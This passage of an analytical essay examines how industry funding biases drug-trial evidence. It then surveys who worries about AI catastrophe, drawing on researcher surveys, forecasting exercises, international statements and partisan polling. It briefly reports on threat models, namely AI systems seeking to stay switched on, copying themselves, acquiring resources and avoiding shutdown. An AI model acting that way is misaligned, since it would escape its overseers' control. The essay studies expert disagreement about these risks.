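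Grant panels bring a different kind of dependence, because their experts usually come from the field they are judging. Danielle Li studied panels at the US National Institutes of Health in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), and found that reviewers favoured applications in their own area but were also better at judging their quality. Their knowledge slightly outweighed their bias, so replacing them with impartial outsiders might make the decisions worse.

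Researchers also know what grant panels like. *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble* argues that where scientists rely on competitive grants, they are less likely to start projects that don't fit the main funders' priorities. This mostly affects which questions they ask, but it undermines agreement on an answer when a project that was never started would have exposed a mistake in that answer.

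Public money can strengthen a company's influence. In one version of Holman and Bruner's simulation, a public agency funded every scientist who ran at least 75 trials a round. A scientist who ran 60 would not qualify, but if the company paid for 20 more, she would receive money from both. Funding the most productive scientists this way made the field less accurate, but public money helped when the agency ignored the trials that the company had paid for.

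Many of the industry-funded researchers in the heartbeat case also held public grants. If a public funder rewards scientists for what a company helped them achieve, the two funders' biases are linked, and the public grants are weaker evidence of independence than an outsider might assume.

### Which remedies work?

Disclosing who funded a study is the most common remedy, and it mainly changes how people read the study. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed American doctors summaries of invented drug trials and randomly varied the funder. The doctors had less confidence in trials with company funding, including the rigorous ones. Their caution is reasonable if sponsored trials tend to exaggerate, but it also penalises good trials. Disclosure also does nothing about trials that companies never publish.

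Reviewers can use disclosures more systematically. *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions* recommends that government agencies treat a study's funding as a separate source of possible bias, without automatically excluding the study. The US National Academies gave similar advice in 2014. This seems sensible because standard checks do not account for the gap that Cochrane found, though nobody has shown how large the adjustment should be.

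Better evidence supports registering trials before they start. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that had not been registered before enrolling patients. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was significantly smaller afterwards. Other rules on reporting results changed in the same years, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Registration also does not force anyone to publish, though it lets readers see that unpublished trials exist. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered from 2006 to 2010, the data she used contained results for only 23%.

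The evidence for mixed funding is weaker. Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, examined 600 highly cited trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of trials funded by industry and other sources. The other funders may have made the trials more impartial, or companies may have shared the cost of trials that were less likely to succeed.

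Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto suggest awarding some grants by lottery among proposals that pass a quality check. In their simulation, a funder that chose at random made it harder for the company to mislead the field. But the average simulated scientist was slightly more likely to be right than wrong, so choosing at random was bound to favour the truth. Where most scientists share a bad method, a lottery would mostly fund that method.

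Independent testing can show directly that a conclusion was wrong. GlaxoSmithKline's trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers, published in 2001, reported that the drug worked and was safe. In 2015 an independent team reanalysed the original data and found that the drug was no better than a placebo and caused serious harm. Such reanalysis is seldom possible. In Siena and colleagues' sample, only one of the 303 trials funded solely by industry had data already available to others.

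Repeating a study is not always enough either. A second team that counted heartbeats would have correctly confirmed that the drugs suppressed irregular ones. The 1989 trial exposed the mistake because it counted deaths. Industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial, so its independence came more from its method than from the people who ran it.

### What an outsider can check

Scientists' funding is easier to trace than their assumptions because only payments leave records, such as contracts, funding disclosures in papers and entries in company accounts. In the United States, drug companies must also report their payments to doctors in a public database. A scientist may not even know that she holds a particular assumption.

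Software now makes funding even easier to trace. In *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research*, DeBono, Amar and colleagues (2025) used a large language model to search 2,046 studies used to assess whether benzene, cobalt and the sweetener aspartame cause cancer. Between 4% and 8% of the studies on each substance disclosed industry funding. The tool was almost always right when it identified a study as industry-funded, but people still had to identify industry groups with neutral names, such as the Benzene Health Research Consortium.

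The records are also incomplete. DeBono and colleagues found 52 studies in which an author worked for industry but disclosed no relationship with it. In the meat review, only 33 of the 63 studies with industry funding declared a conflict of interest. Teimouri and colleagues could not tell whether the industry was involved in another 99 studies.

To detect industrial selection, readers would have to compare scientists who received company funding with those who did not. Checking one scientist at a time would not reveal it, even with complete records, because Morganroth could truthfully say that the money had not changed his views. In the early 1980s, this comparison would have shown that Lown's group, which counted deaths, was much more cautious about giving the drugs.

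## Who worries about AI catastrophe, and who dismisses it?

A trial that counted deaths eventually settled the dispute over heartbeat drugs. Nobody can run such a trial on AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable lasting disaster caused by AI. People who disagree about it mostly disagree about a forecast, so their answers can depend heavily on their assumptions, and it matters where those assumptions came from.

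The concerned think AI catastrophe is likely enough to be a priority, while the sceptics think the risk is negligible, overstated or a distraction. The members of each group have little else in common.

### Several groups on each side

Some of the people who worry about AI catastrophe do safety research for a living, at AI companies, universities or charities. Others, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are eminent machine-learning scientists who became worried late in their careers. Many more come from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, or from the rationalist community, which formed around LessWrong, a website about clear reasoning.

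In September 2026 several safety researchers publicly gave high estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports one. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, who now sees a "meaningful risk" that people will irreversibly lose control of AI "in the very near term".

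Among the sceptics, the machine-learning scientist Yann LeCun puts the chance of catastrophe below 1%. He thinks today's language models lack the understanding of the world that a dangerous machine would need, and that engineers can build safe limits into whatever replaces them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy slowly enough for people to stay in charge of it.

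Scholars of present AI harms, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, have a different complaint. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics of effective altruism think its preoccupation with speculative futures distracts society from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Technologists such as the investor Marc Andreessen expect AI to be mainly beneficial.

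Someone could call AI catastrophe a distraction and still think it 5% likely, because they believe that talking about it harms people who need help now. In experiments with 10,800 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2025 that reading about existential risk made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about present harms. This is good evidence that the public can worry about both, but it doesn't show that funders and legislators will pay for both.

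### Gender, age and nationality

The latest survey of effective altruists, in 2024, had 2,078 respondents. Men made up 69% of those who gave their gender, and women 26%. Three-quarters were white, their average age was 32, and almost 30% had attended one of the world's 25 top-ranked universities.

LessWrong's 2024 survey drew only 279 replies, from people of about the same average age. Respondents were 81% men and 12% women, about half lived in the United States, and 58% worked or studied in computing. LessWrong's *Surveys* page lists a newer poll that opened in December 2025, but it had no results by June 2026. Both communities include people who don't worry about AI. About half of LessWrong's respondents considered themselves at least partly members of the AI alignment community, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

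There seems to be no comparable survey of scholars of AI harms, or of technologists who expect mainly benefits. Several of the best-known scholars of AI harms are women, but they may not be representative of their field. An outsider therefore can't tell which side is more demographically diverse.

AI researchers in general are a partial comparison group for effective altruists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Katja Grace leads the survey at AI Impacts, a research group with ties to the AI safety community. Only about one in ten of the researchers were women, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Effective altruism is mostly male, but less so than AI research, so its share of men is a poor explanation of why its members worry more about AI catastrophe.

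Women in the survey expected less extreme outcomes than men, both good and bad. They were about two-thirds as likely as the average researcher to reply, but there were too few of them for this to change the overall results much. People whose first degree was from Asia were also less likely to reply, and they gave higher estimates of the risk of extinction, which counts against the view that the worry is peculiar to Western subcultures.

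Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are all men who worked on neural networks for decades, and they shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. LeCun did postdoctoral research with Hinton and later worked with Bengio. But Hinton and Bengio became prominent among those who worry about AI catastrophe, and LeCun among the sceptics, a difference that gender, discipline and training cannot explain.

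### What do AI researchers expect?

In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses the survey to support its claim of a "broad consensus" that catastrophe is a significant threat. But it cites the finding that 38% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, which means most put the chance below 10%. The survey shows that many researchers take the risk seriously but disagree widely about its size.

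Critics suspected that researchers who were worried about AI were more likely to respond to the survey. AI Impacts replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Only about 10% of respondents had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median answer was still 5%.

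This convincingly answers the charge that activists produced the result, but it also makes the result less informative. Some of these people could not remember ever thinking about the question. If they would have guessed about 5% whether the danger was large or tiny, under Goldman's rule their answers add no evidence about which it is. Grace, who does not treat the forecasts as reliable, thinks they matter mainly because they refute the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried.

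The survey is also old. Researchers answered it less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and AI systems have since become far more capable. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. A 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had 53% more respondents, but only 4% of those invited replied, compared with 15% for Grace's survey.

Newer forecasts exist, but they concern different people and different disasters.

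| Who answered | When | What they forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 authors of AI papers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on the subject | At least two years later | Nearly the same | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
| 59 people at a summit on existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
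| Panel of AI experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, at some point by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progresses slowly to 2030, 10% if rapidly |
| 272 international experts | Published June 2026 | A given AI risk causes, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

The Harvard figures come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which attributes much of the gap to the audience having chosen to attend. People who go to a talk on extinction don't represent any wider group. The high figures in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) partly reflect a low threshold, since a single hurricane can cost more than $100 billion. A newspaper could report almost any row of the table as "experts' estimate of AI catastrophe", even though the estimates range from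 2% to 50%.

The panel of AI experts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which also polled members of the public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters therefore roughly agree that AI will probably do serious harm, which is a much weaker claim than that it might end humanity.

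Opinion about policy may be changing too. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Researchers could want this because they fear extinction, unemployment or cyberattacks, so the result doesn't show how many expect a catastrophe.

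### Field's survey of 111 experts

People who worry about AI catastrophe and people who dismiss it often accuse each other of not understanding the subject. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts what they knew as well as what they believed. Field invited 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied.

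Their opinions formed two clusters, one around AI as a controllable tool and the other around AI as an uncontrollable agent. People who thought catastrophic risks were overstated also tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own and that we could always turn them off. People who expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself also tended to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

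These are clusters of opinions, not two separate camps. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

Field also asked about ideas from safety research. One is instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Only 37% knew even a little about it, and those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Another is scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

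Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. Similarly, people who can define an astrological term are more likely than average to believe in astrology, but probably not because they learned the term. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was also fairly weak, at −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

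The best test of Field's explanation was an experiment within the survey. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. One, by Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard AI textbook, explained why AI might be hard to control. Another was a magazine article that did not mention catastrophe. Opinions barely moved, whichever text people read. People learn little from a short text, but this was the only part of the survey that could separate the effect of learning from self-selection, and it did not clearly support Field's explanation. The explanation also doesn't fit easily with the 2023 survey, in which the median answer from people who had hardly thought about the subject was the same as everyone else's.

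The survey is even weaker evidence about safety researchers. Field puts them at 9.3% of respondents, which would be about ten people, but the published percentages fit eight people out of 86 better. The safety researchers' average scores appear to come from only seven people. Most belonged to a Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey. They disagreed strongly that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. These differences are large, but so few people, mostly from one fellowship, cannot represent safety researchers in general.

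Ignorance also ran in both directions. The safety researchers knew somewhat less than the others about ordinary machine-learning methods, particularly the harder ones.

Some of the answers are probably out of date. Only 27% thought existing methods could produce AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists, and 42% thought such AI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Field published these results early in 2025. Since then, sceptics who were unworried mainly because they thought such AI was far away have had more reason to reconsider than those who think people can control whatever they build.

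### Two research communities that rarely write together

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace AI safety and AI ethics to different sources. AI safety grew out of the writings of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the rationalist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned some of their worries into engineering problems, such as how to stop a system from exploiting loopholes in its goal. AI ethics draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. When an AI system does harm, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified goal, while ethics scholars tend to look for an inequality the system has copied from society.

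Roytburg and Miller studied how much the AI safety and AI ethics communities work together by searching papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. Only 9.5% of these matched keywords from both lists. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two communities.

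The separation is real but less complete than these figures suggest. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% had matched keywords from both lists. The 83.1% figure is also higher than the figure for safety authors alone (73.5%) or ethics authors alone (68.2%), which is possible only if the calculation treats collaborations involving the mixed authors differently. Keywords also identify only the topics researchers study, so someone who works on stopping a chatbot from leaking private data may count as a safety author and still dismiss worries about extinction.

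On Longino's view, communities that seldom meet are bad at exposing each other's assumptions. But, as with separate teams of women and men, their separation would make any agreement between them more convincing. For example, people in both communities want AI companies to reveal more about how they build and test their systems. Roytburg and Miller instead cite the broad support for the 2023 proposal to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems. That is a poor example, because Gebru, Bender and two colleagues publicly attacked the open letter that proposed the pause for dwelling on hypothetical risks.

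### Are the concerned a closed culture?

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism and existential risk have merged into one through web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Forums and advisers recruit people by telling them that AI is the most important problem. The recruits then produce research and forecasts about it, and the forecasts help to persuade the next recruits. These people may therefore not be independent witnesses, like the followers in Goldman's example who believe whatever their guru says.

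Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) that one set of ideas drives both the race to build human-level AI and much of the fear of it. The acronym stands for the movements that share these ideas: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics.

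James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had already replied to earlier versions of this argument in 2023, objecting that it treats a loose collection of movements as a conspiracy and ignores their left-wing members. A simpler reply is that an idea's ugly origins may explain why people first had it, but critics still have to show that it is wrong. The statistical idea of correlation, for example, still works even though Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed it, were both eugenicists.

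That reply does not address Ahmed and colleagues' argument, which is about how many independent opinions there are. The summit on existential risk in February 2026 illustrates their point. A critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, pointed them to essays promoting some of those ideas, and then polled them. An organiser accepted that a meeting about existential risk selects for such people, but doubted that the essays had changed many answers and thought many attendees had probably replied before reading them.

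The published estimates from that summit ranged from 5% to 95%, so these people do not simply repeat one another's numbers. But none of the 59 put the risk below 5%, even though the median estimate among AI researchers in 2023 was 5%. People in this culture seem to tolerate a lot of disagreement about the size of the risk but very little about whether it is large enough to matter. This pattern could arise without pressure to conform, since people who think the risk is tiny have little reason to attend.

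Worry has also spread beyond these circles. Hinton spent his career in machine learning and publicly changed his mind in 2023. The researchers with Asian first degrees who gave higher estimates are unlikely to have learned them at effective altruist meetings. A closed culture can explain why safety researchers with similar careers agree, but not why so many others share some of their concern. Some of those others may have learned the argument from safety researchers, though, so their agreement may not be fully independent.

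### Do the sceptics pass the same test?

Scholars of AI ethics also share conferences, teachers and a theoretical tradition, and the co-authorship figures suggest they keep to themselves nearly as much as safety researchers do. Nobody seems to have studied their recruitment and habits as Ahmed and colleagues studied those of AI safety researchers, but this lack of research isn't evidence that they are more open.

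Many machine-learning scientists who doubt the danger have spent years watching systems fail at simple tasks and predictions of human-level AI come to nothing. This shared experience gives them relevant knowledge, but it could mislead them all at once if the technology has changed. Technologists who expect mainly benefits often invest in AI or build it, so they share an interest in its success.

The sceptics are a more varied group than the people who came to AI safety through effective altruism. By Tucker's standard, that should make their agreement harder to explain by a single bias. But although they all reject catastrophe as a priority, they do not support one another's reasons for doing so. Andreessen thinks AI will transform the world for the better, whereas Gebru and Bender think companies have greatly exaggerated what it can do. If either side is right about the technology, much of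 the other's case fails.

Many people who worry about AI catastrophe accept much the same argument, that people would struggle to control systems more capable than themselves, and that such systems might pursue goals nobody intended. Their agreement is more coherent than that of people who dismiss the risk, but a single mistake in the argument would undermine much of that agreement.

### When the two sides talked

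If either side were simply uninformed, a long conversation should bring the two closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute held such a conversation in 2023 between 11 people concerned about AI catastrophe and 11 sceptics, and reported the result in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The concerned participants were all experts on AI or its risks. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, who had good forecasting records on other subjects but no special knowledge of AI.

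Over about two months, the concerned participants and the sceptics read, argued, and answered questions about each other's views. Neither group changed its estimates much. At the end, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%.

The organisers also asked the participants to find cruxes, events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was independent testers concluding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants expected that learning whether one of the strongest cruxes had happened would narrow the gap between them, roughly 20 percentage points, by only about one point.

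This makes it unlikely that the disagreement came entirely from ignorance of the other side's arguments. The two groups expected fairly similar things over the next few years and differed mainly about what would follow. The sceptics thought that a claim as extreme as extinction needs very strong evidence, while the concerned thought that creating machines more capable than people is so unusual that past experience is little reassurance. Nobody could have settled which starting point was right from the facts available in 2023.

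The sceptics and the concerned agreed more when the question was broader. Asked about the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, compared with 40% for the concerned. Much of their dispute about this century is therefore about how soon AI might cause such harm and how severe it might be.

With 22 participants, the study cannot show how experts in general would respond. The sceptics also did not represent all the groups described above. Superforecasters who find extinction improbable differ from scholars who think the subject harms marginalised people, and a similar exercise with those scholars might depend more on values than on forecasts.

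### What have scientists in different countries agreed on?

The best-known joint statement on AI risk is a single sentence from 2023, in which hundreds of scientists and company leaders called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, so someone who thinks extinction is 1% likely could sign it as honestly as someone who thinks it is 50% likely.

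The International AI Safety Report draws on a far wider range of people. Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries, including China and the United States, nominated people to advise on the first full edition in January 2025. Its senior advisers that year included both Hinton and the sceptical Narayanan. Agreement among such a varied group ought to be informative, so it matters where the agreement ends. The experts accepted that AI was already causing some harms, such as fraud and fake sexual images. They also agreed that existing systems were not capable enough to cause loss of control. But they disagreed about how likely loss of control was. Some considered it implausible, others considered it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but worth attention because it would be so severe.

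The second edition, in February 2026, again judged existing systems incapable of escaping human control, though it noted improvements in relevant abilities. People misuse the report when they cite it as an international consensus either that AI may soon destroy humanity or that the danger is imaginary.

Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint warnings at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, they stated that unsafe AI might pose catastrophic or even existential risks within our lifetimes. They also proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. At later meetings in Venice and Shanghai, they again warned that humans could lose control of AI. Because the Chinese and Western governments are rivals, national interest doesn't easily explain why both groups signed.

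However, nationality is a weaker safeguard here than it looks. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, two of the most prominent Chinese participants, earned their doctorates in the United States and worked there for years. The organisers also invited people who already cared about safety, so we cannot tell from the statements how common the view is among Chinese scientists. The higher estimates from researchers with Asian first degrees are better evidence of this, because Grace and colleagues invited authors without regard to their opinions.

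Hinton, Bengio and Russell all signed the 2023 sentence and the Beijing statement, worked on the International AI Safety Report, and co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science* with 25 authors, several of them Chinese. An outsider who treated these documents as four separate endorsements would be counting some of the same people four times.

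## How do political views line up with views on AI risk?

Scientists from rival countries have signed joint warnings about AI, but people in different countries can share a political outlook. If nearly everyone who worries about AI catastrophe had similar political views, an outsider might suspect that politics had shaped their forecasts.

Agreement among specialists could be evidence about what AI will do. Most voters and political leaders know about AI second-hand, so their opinions are better evidence of what people want governments to do about it.

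### How specialists describe their politics

Effective altruists lean heavily to the left. In the movement's 2024 survey, 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left and 4.5% on the right or centre-right. Another 12% chose the centre and 7% called themselves libertarians. The imbalance was larger in *EA Survey 2022*, at 76.6% to 2.9%. Of 292 people who were centre-left in 2022 and answered again in 2024, 11% had moved to the centre. Many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare, so these figures are only a rough guide to the politics of people who worry about AI.

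LessWrong's readers are more politically mixed. In the site's 2024 survey, 36% of those who chose a political label called themselves liberals, 28% libertarians, 18% social democrats and 5% conservatives. Libertarians have a political reason to doubt the danger of AI, because most proposed remedies involve more government control, which they tend to dislike. But the survey results do not show how many of the libertarian respondents worry about AI.

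The closest thing to a political survey of safety researchers comes from AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports on about 125 alignment researchers, whom the company recruited in 2024, mostly through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. About 55% were progressive to some extent, and only four people, or 3%, were conservative. The company warned that having so few conservatives could cause the same problems as in academia. Recruiting this way probably overrepresented researchers who belong to those two communities.

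The surveys used different labels, but safety researchers seem to be no further left than the American college teachers surveyed in 2016–17, though even fewer of them are conservative.

Nobody seems to have surveyed the sceptics' politics, but the best-known sceptics differ widely. Marc Andreessen endorsed Donald Trump for president in 2024, Yann LeCun has often criticised Trump in public, and AI ethics scholars such as Timnit Gebru draw on left-wing criticism of corporate power. These few examples can't replace a survey, but they show that people on the left can take either side, so left-wing politics alone can't explain why some specialists worry about AI catastrophe and others dismiss it.

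### Voters in the United States

Whether AI looks like a partisan issue among Americans depends on what pollsters ask. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* covers extinction, while YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers how serious people think AI's risks are in general. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026) reports whether people see AI as risky for society at all. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked workers whether they worried about losing work to AI.

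| Poll | Answer | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2026 | Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives |
| YouGov, September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison, July 2026 | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% of Democrats | 84% of Republicans |
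| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Somewhat or very worried about losing their job or hours to AI | 50% of employed Democrats | 32% of employed Republicans |

Most people in both parties see at least some risk. A gap between left and right appears when pollsters ask about very serious risks or particular harms, and it is about as wide for jobs (18 points) as for extinction (17 points). The comparison is rough because one poll sorted people by party and the other by ideology, but it suggests that people on the left are more worried about AI in general, and that their answers about extinction partly reflect that general worry. In an April poll (Fox News 2026), 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable view of AI, while 53% of Republicans had a favourable one.

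The gap over extinction is new. In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. The 2026 poll probably used much the same wording. The question is ambiguous, because someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but horrifying could reasonably answer "very concerned".

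AI improved enormously between the two polls, but that probably doesn't fully explain why liberals became more worried, since conservatives saw the same progress and did not. Liberals may put more trust in the scientists who gave warnings, or they may have turned against AI because a Republican president was promoting it. Under a Democratic president, conservatives were, if anything, slightly more worried than liberals.

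Other worries divide people less. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 79% about its effect on children's development. The survey's extinction question covered any technology, not just AI, and the parties differed by only nine points (46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans). Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning, compared 16 worries about AI and found that politics had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, though conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. Its full model, which included several demographic traits, explained only 8% of the differences between people, so how somebody votes is a poor guide to how much they worry.

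How many people fear extinction also depends on how the question is worded. In late September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Yet Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that only 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely. In the same report, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and about 2% both named AI and thought extinction was likely.

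Many people who worry about AI also fear something different from what safety researchers fear. When a Quinnipiac University poll asked voters to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. The first group's answer does not show that they agree with Geoffrey Hinton that machines might escape human control.

Americans agree more about what the government should do. Ortutay and Sanders of the Associated Press report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) that 64% of adults hold that view and that worries cross party lines. About eight in ten consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In a Fox News poll, Republicans were much more comfortable than Democrats with autonomous weapons (52% to 27%), but at least nine in ten in each party wanted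 a human to make the final decision on a strike that could kill people.

### Voters in Britain

In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of British adults were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. This figure is not directly comparable with the American ones because "a threat to humanity" is vaguer than the end of the human race.

Views on AI also vary with politics in Britain. NatCen (2025), a social research institute, found that people with right-wing views were more positive about the benefits of a range of AI applications, which resembles the American pattern. But Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, based on a survey of 2,911 adults in December 2025, found that voters who had left the governing Labour Party were markedly more concerned about AI than those who had stayed. Former Labour voters who no longer trusted the state to act tended to move to Reform UK, a right-wing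 populist party.

These figures concern AI in general, so they don't show whether the British left or right worries more about catastrophe. They may reflect a tendency for people to worry more about AI when they distrust the government promoting it. Labour has promoted AI in Britain, as Trump has in the United States, and in both countries some of the most worried voters are those who have turned against the government. This explanation would also fit the American figures from 2023. However, Diffusion sells its method of sorting voters by their attitudes to AI. Generally anxious people might also worry about AI and leave Labour for separate reasons.

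### How leaders changed their positions

In early 2025, leaders on both left and right were turning away from talk of AI catastrophe. On his first day back in office in January, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety. In February, Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and Britain's Labour government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

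Republicans soon disagreed about AI regulation. Trump's budget bill included a measure to block state AI laws for up to ten years, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Many opponents wanted to protect children, artists or states' rights, so the vote is poor evidence that senators feared extinction. A bill that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed that September is better evidence, because it would require federal tests of advanced AI systems for dangers including loss of control.

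In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely.

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck also signed, as did Susan Rice, a Democrat who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories include Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who was once America's most senior military officer, Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, and Prince Harry.

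Religious leaders have their own reasons for concern about AI. Pope Leo XIV made AI a theme of his papacy within days of his election in May 2025. His first encyclical (a formal teaching letter), *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. In October 2026, according to Catholic World News, he told AI scientists that humans must keep control of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. Someone could share these concerns and still think AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction.

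Trump's position changed during the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. The same week, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" and introduce mandatory safeguards and testing. In early November, according to Reuters, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

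Trump has called the danger from AI a hoax, and he has also worried about China's progress, which is a reason not to slow down even if the danger is real. His acceptance of guardrails therefore does not show whether he now takes the danger more seriously. He also had an electoral reason to soften his tone. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI, and that arguments over data centres had become prominent in major races before the November midterm elections.

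### What a politically broad list can show

The people who signed the Statement on Superintelligence are so varied that one party's bias is a poor explanation of their agreement. Bannon and Rice, who both signed, have no party, ideology or patron in common. By Tucker's standard, a list this varied should be more convincing than a longer one from a single movement.

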